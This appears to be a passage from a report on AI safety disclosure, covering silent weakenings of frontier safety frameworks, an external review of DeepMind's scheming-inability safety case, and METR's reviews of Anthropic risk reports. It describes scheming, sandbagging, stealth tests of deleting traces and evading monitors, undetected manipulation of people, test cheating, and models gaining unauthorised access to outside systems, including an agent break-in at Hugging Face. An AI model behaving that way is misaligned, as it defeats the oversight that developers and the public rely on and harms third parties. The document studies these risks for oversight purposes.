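| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first to second | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, first to second | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Zhu leaves them out of the rate. This is reasonable for a measure of how well companies describe their changes, but it means the least informative company doesn't affect the total. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to about 71% and the lenient rate to about 43%.

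Long explanations did not do much to reduce silent changes. Anthropic's account of its revision from version 2.2 to 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words, but 58 of the 86 changes were still silent under the strict standard. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have a lower rate of silent changes, although eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

A redline is a copy of a document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for this one, its largest. Zhu examined one of the five, which made five material changes. The redline showed all of them, but the written explanations published with it failed to identify two of them under the strict standard.

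### Whether companies hide the bad news

Zhu traced 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, and 230 of them (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This count leaves out 173 new commitments. Counting each of those as a strengthening would lower the share to 48%. Neither figure is clearly the right one. A new promise to hold a meeting does not make up for a lost promise to pause training, but a company that replaces an obsolete promise with a better one has not become less safe.

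Zhu also found that companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). If the changes were independent, chance would produce such a gap only about 2% of the time, but they aren't fully independent because one team often writes the whole account of a revision. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, although some of those comparisons involve very few strengthenings (only two for OpenAI).

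On the lenient standard, the gap almost disappears, with companies saying nothing about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. The difference is in the partly announced changes, where a company mentions the topic without saying that its promise has become weaker.

The coding is least reliable at the boundary between "announced" and "partly announced". No human coded the documents independently of Zhu. A Claude model did the first pass, Zhu checked about a third of the results one by one and sampled the rest, and further runs of Claude tested the coding. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed with Zhu almost perfectly on which changes were material, but agreement on whether the company had announced them fell below the level usually required for even tentative conclusions.

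The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is safer to quote. However, counting whole sections instead of single commitments lowers it to 49%. Anthropic makes Claude and also made 165 of the 392 changes, which is awkward. Zhu has released the texts and every coding decision, so others can repeat the work with human coders.

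Zhu proposes that the law should require companies to list every material change to a commitment and its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. California's SB 53 calls for a justification when a framework changes, and the EU Code calls for a changelog, but a company can satisfy either with the kind of general statement that left a third of the changes only partly announced. The proposal seems well worth adopting. Compliance would take little effort, since the people who revise a framework can compare two versions in seconds, and the coders' agreement on which changes were material suggests that a regulator could enforce the requirement. A redline alone would be weaker, because a company could bury one important edit among hundreds of trivial ones. Under Zhu's proposal, companies would remain free to weaken their commitments if they disclosed the change.

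### Missing bias audits in New York

Researchers can learn little about an AI tool when the documents about it are missing. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audit results and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for this material and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tools.

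The students found audit reports for only 18 of these employers, about 5%, but they could not tell how many of the others broke the law. An employer has to publish an audit only if it uses a tool that the law covers, and the students could not see which employers did. If 5% of them used such a tool, about 20 had to publish and nearly all of those complied, but if half did, about 195 had to publish and fewer than one in ten complied.

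Employers also have considerable freedom to decide that the law does not cover them. Under the city's rule, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A manager who glances at a score and then reads the application can argue that the score was only one factor. An employer with a poor impact ratio has a strong reason to argue this, so published audits may be more favourable than those kept private. A missing report could therefore mean that the employer does not use a hiring tool, uses one that the rule does not cover, put the report where nobody could find it, or is breaking the law.

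In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city enforced the law. The city's department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department also relied mainly on complaints, which were rare. Applicants who don't know about a tool can't complain about it.

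The city could remove much of the ambiguity by requiring every large employer to publish either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. Some employers would sign falsely, but even a false statement would give investigators a claim to check against the company's software contracts.

### Why the documents are thin or flattering

Sociologists who study organisations have proposed several reasons why documents come out this way, and the reasons point to different remedies.

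Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) attributes NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 partly to what she calls structural secrecy. Work in a large organisation is so specialised that people in each part see only their own piece, and nobody sees how small departures from the rules add up. By the same reasoning, people writing a changelog list the changes they set out to make and overlook the rest, without necessarily hiding anything. The Nimrod's fire hazard arose in a similar way, from a series of separate design changes.

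John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977) proposed that organisations adopt the policies and procedures outsiders expect because this earns them legitimacy, but keep the daily work separate so that the policies do not interfere with it. Sociologists call this decoupling. Nils Brunsson, in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), similarly argued that an organisation can satisfy one audience with talk and another with action.

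Zhu thinks the failure to mention weakenings fits decoupling better than structural secrecy, which gives no reason for the omissions to favour the company. This is right as far as it goes, but the evidence is thin because the pattern depends on the strict standard. Zhu also acknowledges that people who write changelogs may just be proudest of what they added. Flattering disclosure is clearer in the Transparency Index, which found that twelve companies publish capability results and only four publish risk results. Even there, decoupling adds little to the simpler explanation that companies advertise.

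In *The Audit Society* (1997), which dealt mainly with the spread of auditing in Britain, the accounting scholar Michael Power argued more broadly that auditors often cannot judge the work itself, so they check the organisation's system for controlling it. The organisation then changes to become easy to audit, and everyone takes comfort from the result whether or not the work has improved. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people demand more auditing. The Nimrod's auditors, who checked only the procedure, fit this description closely.

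One detail of the Transparency Index also fits Power's account of companies learning to be auditable. In 2025 Wan and colleagues gave companies sample answers for the first time. IBM set out almost every disclosure in the format of the samples, and its score rose by 31 points. But IBM also published facts that almost no other company did, including that one of its models had cost about $10 million to build. That figure is useful whatever IBM's motive for publishing it. Power's account is hard to test because a rising score fits both an empty ritual and real openness, and only someone who could see the work that the disclosures describe could tell which it was.

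Zhu's proposal could help distinguish the first two explanations. If companies leave changes out because no one person sees them all, requiring companies to list them should solve most of the problem, and they should hardly object. If companies benefit from the omissions, they will lobby against the requirement or hide the important changes in long lists. The Boeing inquiries did not settle the same question.

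### Disclosure is not safety

None of these studies measured whether any system was safe. A company can earn a point on the Transparency Index by thoroughly describing tests its model failed, and in some cases by saying that it lacks a piece of information and naming who has it. OpenAI had the second-best framework in Stelling and colleagues' ranking and was one of the four companies that adequately reported their risk tests, but its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. One incident does not show that OpenAI's documents were useless, and a company that published nothing might have had a worse incident that never became public.

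Openness could still be a sign of care, since a company that has done the tests can more easily report them. To find out, researchers would have to compare disclosure scores with later harm, as Lee's and Ren's teams did when they matched medical devices to recalls. The nearest equivalent for general-purpose models would be a count of incidents, but most incident reports come from the developers themselves, so the most open companies would report the most incidents and look the least safe.

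## An outside review of one published safety case

To find out whether a company's reasoning is sound, someone has to test the steps of its argument, not just count what it discloses. This is possible only if the developer has written the argument down. Google DeepMind published one such argument in May 2025. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Mary Phuong and colleagues, includes a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the company's most capable model.

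The case concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind considered the danger that a scheming model used by its own staff might sabotage code, sabotage research, or steer people towards bad decisions. Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if its intentions were bad. They did not try to show that its intentions are good, which would be much harder.

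### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind argued that a model needs both situational awareness and stealth to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one. Situational awareness is the ability of a model to work out and use relevant details of the setting it is running in. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, for example by deleting the traces of a forbidden action.

| Step in the argument | Support that DeepMind offered | Doubts that DeepMind raised itself |
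|---|---|---|
| Severe harm takes stealth at the level of the most skilled humans | Ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm, and staff will watch AI as closely | AI works faster and has more opportunities, and companies may save money by watching it less |
| Severe harm takes basic situational awareness | Expert consensus | Researchers disagree about how much awareness it takes |
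| The model lacks that much stealth | It did not match people across five tests | The tests may be too hard or too specific, and very few people took them for comparison |
| The model lacks basic situational awareness | It failed most of eleven tests | The tests may be too hard or too specific, and the model may have underperformed on purpose |

In one of the stealth tests, the model works as a customer support agent and has to resolve as many tickets as it can. It can work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks for violations and penalises any it finds. In a typical awareness test, a settings file limits how much text the model can write, and the model can finish its task only if it notices the limit and edits the file.

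Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth challenges and two of the eleven awareness challenges. In two of the stealth tests, it succeeded in about 44% and 35% of attempts, similar to human performance. It never succeeded at eight of the awareness challenges in 50 attempts. By the rule of three, 50 failures are still consistent with a success rate of about 6% per attempt. A model that a large company uses every day gets far more than 50 attempts.

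DeepMind's logic is sound in that if harm requires two abilities, a model that lacks either one is safe. DeepMind can therefore be wrong about one ability and still be right about harm. How much security this adds depends on whether both sets of tests could mislead for the same reason. Suppose a reader has a 20% doubt about each set. If the doubts were independent, the chance that both sets mislead would be 4%. But a model that recognised the tests and deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging, could distort both sets at once. If there is a 10% chance of that, the chance that both sets mislead is at least 10%.

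### How the reviewers worked

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, went through the argument step by step. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of the review's authors, Robin Bloomfield, had helped develop, so their good opinion of it deserves some caution.

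Each reviewer first read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts, so that nobody's opinion would influence the others. The team then checked the scope of the claim and the logic of each step, and drew its own model of the system. After that, it worked out how such a system might cause severe harm, weighed the test results, and wrote arguments against the safety case.

Much of what Barrett and colleagues found was already in their pooled notes from the first reading. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more at that stage. The later work mostly tied those doubts to particular steps in the argument. Two reviewers also tried Bloomfield and Rushby's method of weighing evidence by likelihoods. They found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they did not find its outputs directly useful.

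The finished list contains 20 defeaters, and the reviewers credit ten of them to DeepMind. Companies rarely publish so many reasons to doubt their own conclusions. But DeepMind mostly listed its doubts without resolving them. It still expected the case to hold in the near future, but did not estimate the remaining risk or give a reason to accept it.

### What the main claim covers

DeepMind's main claim is that an AI model in a given deployment could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned. Barrett and colleagues could not tell exactly what this meant, because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had described it as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and had left society to decide the threshold. The reviewers set their own, based partly on a British government scale: a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100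 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

The meaning of "deployment" was just as unclear. DeepMind said it meant internal use, which could be by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who maintain Android, Chrome and Search. A model that helps write updates for billions of phones needs a much stronger safety case than one that summarises papers for researchers.

DeepMind also did not describe the system around the model. The reviewers drew a diagram of such a system with eleven parts, including the memory that carries information between sessions, the tools the model can use, the monitors, and the people who can shut it down. They write that DeepMind's evaluations test only one part, the language model. This is slightly overstated, since DeepMind gave the model files it could edit and software that let it plan and act. But the tests left out most of the rest, such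 as what a model might learn about its surroundings over many sessions.

The main claim was also broader than the argument for it. Phuong and colleagues wrote mostly about harm through scheming, but the claim covers any harm from a misaligned model. The reviewers understood from DeepMind that this was intentional, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the claim depends on how well people supervise the model as well as on what the model can do, so testing the model alone could not establish it.

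### Whether severe harm takes stealth

DeepMind's argument assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues looked for counterexamples and found two they considered especially clear. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and cost it over $460 million.

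One bad change got through the ordinary checks and did its damage before anyone could stop it, and nobody in either company needed to hide anything for that to happen. A scheming model with permission to make such changes could do the same on purpose, and the change might look like an honest mistake.

The CrowdStrike example is stronger, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could also reply that neither incident significantly harmed humanity, and that both were accidents, whereas it was writing about people who try to sabotage a company. The reply about accidents is weak, because someone who wants to cause an outage should be able to do at least as much damage as someone who causes one by mistake. The reply about severity is better, but DeepMind can make it only if it states its threshold.

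In the diagram of its argument, DeepMind cites "threat modelling and examples" to support this assumption. The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph in which DeepMind argues that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. They also read the sources DeepMind cited for its expert consensus on situational awareness. In one of them, Ngo and colleagues argue that awareness makes deception possible, as DeepMind said, but they also discuss ways for AI to go wrong that need no awareness.

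The reviewers wrote out routes to severe harm that need little or no stealth, to see what else the argument might have missed. In one, a safety researcher gives an agent a badly isolated test environment with real credentials and internet access. They also warned that many copies of a model, each with limited permissions, could coordinate through shared resources to do what no single copy could. About three months later, OpenAI's agents used a shared software store to organise the break-in at Hugging Face. The incident shows that these routes were realistic, though it happened at another company and is not evidence about Gemini.

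### How far the test results reach

For each set of tests, Barrett and colleagues separated the narrow claim that the model does badly on these particular tasks from the broad claim that it lacks the ability that would matter in real use. For both stealth and situational awareness, they judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim and weakly supported the broad one, which the safety case depends on.

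The eleven awareness tests offer less evidence than their number suggests. In nine of them, the model has to realise that it must change a settings file to finish a task, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. A model could also fail all nine because it gives up easily or uses its tools badly, even if it understands its situation well.

The reviewers valued two of the five stealth tests most. In one, the model has to spot a chance to do something subversive and then remove the evidence. In the other, it has to phrase forbidden content so that an automatic monitor misses it. Poor results on these two tests are evidence that the model lacks stealth. Failing the customer support test is weaker evidence, because a model that plans badly would fail it too. The reviewers thought the remaining two tests, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as people, counted weakly against DeepMind's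 claim.

### Three arguments against the safety case

The reviewers also wrote three countercases, each arguing that DeepMind has not justified its conclusion. Barrett and colleagues say they were not trying to show that severe harm will happen.

In one countercase, the reviewers challenge the use of evaluations. DeepMind had offered no argument to rule out sandbagging, although it had listed the possibility among its own doubts. The problem is worst in tests of situational awareness, since a model with this ability could use it to recognise the test and hide the ability. The reviewers add that, as with an airliner's most critical systems, testing alone cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates that claims about severe harm often require. That is true, but the objection applies to every safety case that relies mainly on tests of a model's behaviour, and a developer could improve this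 one only by adding other kinds of evidence.

Another countercase concerns human oversight. DeepMind did not say who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene, or who can switch the model off. Reviewers get tired, come to trust a tool that is usually right, and cannot read everything a fast model produces. A thousand copies of one model may make the same mistake at the same time, which a thousand employees are unlikely to do. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection in 35% to 56% of attempts, which supports the concern about oversight.

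The last countercase is the most useful for judging assurance documents in general. Barrett and colleagues give four reasons for their view that product tests cannot justify releasing a system that could cause severe harm unless there is also evidence about how the organisation builds, tests and supervises it.

- **Versions change.** A result for one version of a model says little about the next unless somebody controls the changes and repeats the tests.
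- **The testing software can be wrong.** Somebody has to check it independently, because the model may even have helped to write it.
- **Managers can overrule safety staff.** A good score does not tell anyone whether the company would delay a launch or pay for enough reviewers next year.
- **The testers need to be competent.** DeepMind called some of its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and advised readers to take its human comparison scores with a pinch of salt. The reviewers would expect a company with strict standards for its safety staff to fix such problems before relying on the results.

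The problem with versions also appears in DeepMind's later work. For its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, the company ran the stealth and awareness tests on an earlier version, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It then used more general capability tests to conclude that the final version was not materially different. That conclusion may well be right, but readers can trust it only if they trust the process behind it, and the stealth scores contain no information about that process.

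Evidence about an organisation is also easy to fake. An independent adviser signed off the Nimrod's safety case, and a company can get a management certificate while running weak tests. Such evidence helps show whether test results are reliable and still apply, but it cannot replace the results.

### Whether the standard was fair

Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case as if DeepMind had used it to decide on a deployment, though they said they didn't know whether it had. DeepMind may have meant it as research. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory and sets no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The public release of Gemini 2.5 Pro also came before the safety case. Before Phuong's paper appeared, Fortune (2025) had criticised Google for releasing the model without a model card.

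If the safety case was research, some of the criticism is too harsh, because a research paper does not normally include a log of every hazard or name the manager who can stop a launch. DeepMind may also have had such records and not published them, as the reviewers acknowledge. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, as Leveson recommends, to counter the bias of people who argue for safety. This is a good way to find faults, but it does not give a balanced estimate of the risk.

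The reviewers praised the safety case for its clear structure and thoughtful evaluations, and said it was more explicit about its own weaknesses than most public justifications for releasing a model. They blamed its gaps on the state of the field. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) likewise credits DeepMind for the detail it gave and for making the tests public, but notes that the tests measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do.

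However, Google later used the argument in a report that supported a release. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google replied that this was unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. The model had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven awareness challenges. According to the same report, these tests have no explicit risk acceptance criteria. Google still used them to dismiss a worrying finding, so it is fair to hold the argument to the higher standard.

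The reviewers could do this without access to the model because Phuong and colleagues had written down their assumptions. An outsider who knew only that Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved two of five challenges and two of eleven would have had almost nothing to disagree with. DeepMind had stated that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm, so the reviewers could look for a counterexample, and they found one in the news. But the document did not show that the model was safe, and a closer reading could not have settled the question without better tests and records of how well DeepMind's staff actually supervise their models.

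### What DeepMind did next

DeepMind does not seem to have replied publicly to the review. Shah and Farquhar (2026), two members of DeepMind's safety team, describe the stealth and awareness tests in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* without mentioning the review. They say the tests are meant to measure what a model could do if nobody monitored it, and whether it could evade a monitor on tasks that need difficult reasoning. Both aims are more modest than proving that a model could not cause severe harm.

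Some of the company's later work addresses the reviewers' concerns, although nothing shows that the review prompted it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the review, makes stealth and situational awareness a capability level that the company tracks. Google promises that once a model reaches this level, it will periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from high-stakes uses inside the company. The framework requires a full safety case only at higher levels.

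In May, a team that included at least three of the safety case's authors published *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026). The paper tests whether Gemini models try to scheme when they get the chance, using the code that Google's alignment researchers work on. This setting is much closer to real internal use than a file that limits how much a model can write. The models did not scheme unprompted, but they sometimes schemed or attempted sabotage when the prompt encouraged them to act more independently or gave them a hidden goal. These results also concern what models tend to do, a subject deliberately left out of the safety case.

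Barrett and colleagues make recommendations that would have saved them much of their time. They want developers to state which decision a safety case supports, which system and setting it covers, which parts they consider weakest, and what change would invalidate it. Developers who must withhold evidence should say that it exists and explain what it contributes to the argument. The company should sign the case instead of named employees, because the company is responsible for the release and people find it easier to criticise an organisation than a colleague.

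Timing is a harder problem. DeepMind expected its case to hold for immediate successors within four months, but the review appeared eleven months after the case, when Gemini 3 Pro had been out for about five months. The reviewers suggest that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early because of gaps they noticed almost at once, and asked for the missing information before doing anything else.

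## Assessments made with access to the developer

Barrett and colleagues had little contact with Google DeepMind, so they had to imagine much of the system around Gemini. METR, the nonprofit whose researchers studied the break-in at Hugging Face, has worked much more closely with Anthropic. It published reviews of the company's risk reports in October 2025 and in March, May, October and November 2026. These reviews help show what access adds, because METR often recorded what it thought before and after receiving private information.

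The first risk report, which Bowman's team wrote on Claude Opus 4, covered only sabotage. Anthropic has since moved to broader reports that also cover AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is more than 60 pages long and is based on eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment throughout a model, unknown to the company, is "very unlikely". METR has usually reviewed such claims one at a time, asking whether the evidence is complete, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether it agrees with the claim.

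### A question that corrected the report

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR its drafts with and without the planned redactions, an internal critique, and samples of data from its tests. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one.

Several of the assumptions concerned the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Anthropic's staff look for signs of bad intentions in this reasoning, which is a less reliable guide if training has rewarded or punished the model for what it writes there. Anthropic first answered that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A careful reader of the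 draft could not have found this error, because the draft was consistent with what Anthropic then believed. The error was found because METR's question was specific enough that Anthropic had to check.

To check whether it could trust the answers, METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen them, so that a misleading answer might show up as a discrepancy. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistency. The method is good, but a single interview is a weak check on a company of that size.

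During the review, the number of significant issues listed in METR's text fell from six in an earlier version to three in the published one, and the number of minor issues fell from 17 to nine. Some of the issues in the published version were new. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. Although the reviewers had the unredacted text, they could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation, adjusted for better methods, had gone into the newer model, so they had to take at least one important figure on trust.

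### Private answers about Claude Opus 4.6

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), came out in March and concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and asked more than two dozen questions. It thought the redactions were reasonable, but that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. It would also have added operational security to the label on one redaction, which gave only public safety as the reason. The redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

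Anthropic's answers to METR's questions mattered more. METR dropped three objections and softened a fourth after Anthropic explained things that were not in the report. One objection was that Anthropic had called a test result unreliable without stating the result. Anthropic told METR privately that the model had scored low, and METR dropped the objection.

Other answers gave METR new reasons for doubt. Anthropic said that a published test of how well a model could carry out a hidden task had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at such tasks than its published score suggested. This was reassuring about the model, but it made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments. METR also learned that an automatic scan for harmful incentives in the model's training had failed to run on 4% of the training environments. Anthropic's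 staff had done a basic check of those environments by hand.

A reader of the public documents could have made some of METR's other objections. For example, the 2025 report listed assumptions that had to stay true, including that no other major AI developer used Claude on a large scale, and the new report left this one out. METR also had evidence from its own tests, in which it caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not checked the two models in the same way.

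METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two main disagreements about the strength of the evidence. It thought that Opus 4.6 might have recognised the alignment tests, and that Anthropic had shown very little about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

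### The survey of 16 employees

For that upper limit, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because its models had become too capable for most of its tests of autonomous work. In its February 2026 Risk Report, the company used the same survey to argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic asked the staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools, and reported that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined".

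The model's system card had already disclosed that five people first gave a different answer. Three had said that it was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) draws on the questionnaire and on Anthropic's summary of the follow-up. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. The wording may also have influenced people, because a heading above the most important question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

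METR also learned that one of the five people had never directly answered the question about the threshold. Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no, and in its original review METR called that a significant problem. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, four of them only after the follow-up, and that one had never directly answered.

Anthropic could have published the questionnaire with almost no effort, and readers could then have found most of these faults without special access. METR agreed with the company's conclusion but thought the report's evidence did not establish it. If METR had relied only on what Anthropic presented, it would probably have disagreed. METR's own tests persuaded it, as did months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated a field of science.

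### An incident that turned up while staff gathered records

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts.

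According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged and found no other case as serious.

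Anthropic, not METR, discovered this incident, because its staff had to put the records in order for an outsider, a benefit of access that a review would not normally mention. The incident also affects how to read the March review, in which METR took some comfort from the model's record in public use. That record was still accurate, since the January incident happened in a test, but neither METR nor Anthropic knew about the incident in March. In its first review, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into documenting incidents and to share them with reviewers.

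### The November 2026 assessment

The two reviews METR published in autumn 2026 were based on very different access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. The company had engaged them before announcing new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they did not have the access the announcement described.

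From 12 August to 29 October, another METR team studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. The team learned when each model had become available to most employees, including unreleased models that outsiders could not date from public launches. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

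METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3, and its team did not fully agree.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025 the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed other assumptions, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned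 to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and called this judgement very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

### What the public version left out

METR used the same access to check what Anthropic had told the public in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a level of ability meant to give warning before the danger becomes serious.

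*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the two versions. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

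The public sentence was a fair summary of Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company was. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's broader verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's correction appeared almost four months after 15 July. If Anthropic was working at twice its old pace, it made about as much progress in that time as it used to in seven or eight months.

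METR could state these conclusions freely but could not show why it had reached them. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

### Why Anthropic redacted the evidence

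Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that after publication Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. McCandlish also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

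Anthropic's reason for secrecy is stronger than it would be in most industries, because if the danger is that AI research speeds up too much, publicly describing how one company sped it up could make the danger worse. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company was preparing to go public that month. A reader cannot tell how much each motive contributed, and Brinsa notes that METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it. In the October 2025 and March 2026 reviews, METR had assessed the redactions and mostly approved of them.

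Readers of the November assessment therefore depend heavily on METR's judgement. They have to trust that METR asked for the right data and that Anthropic's data were correct. They also have to trust METR's interpretation, which is harder because METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine them. Another competent team might have settled on 1.4 from the same evidence.

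METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. This is very useful because readers at least know which conclusions to treat with caution. It would be more useful if a second evaluator, chosen by someone other than Anthropic or METR, could read the same evidence and report whether it agreed.

### Comparing the reviews

The table covers the four rounds of review for which METR saw more than the report itself.

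| Review | What METR saw | What it agreed with | What it disputed | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, written answers, one staff interview | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is low | How far the tests could rule out hidden misalignment | Review before publication; it made no changes |
| METR, March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | The sensitivity of the alignment tests, and the evidence on the limits of the model's abilities | Redaction and veto; METR reworded one minor objection |
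| METR, May 2026 | The staff questionnaire and other internal material | Risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Whether the report's evidence established this | Redaction and veto; it used neither |
| METR, November 2026 | The private report, extensive internal data, about fifteen interviews | Catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low | Whether the models were still below the early-warning threshold | Redaction of non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence |

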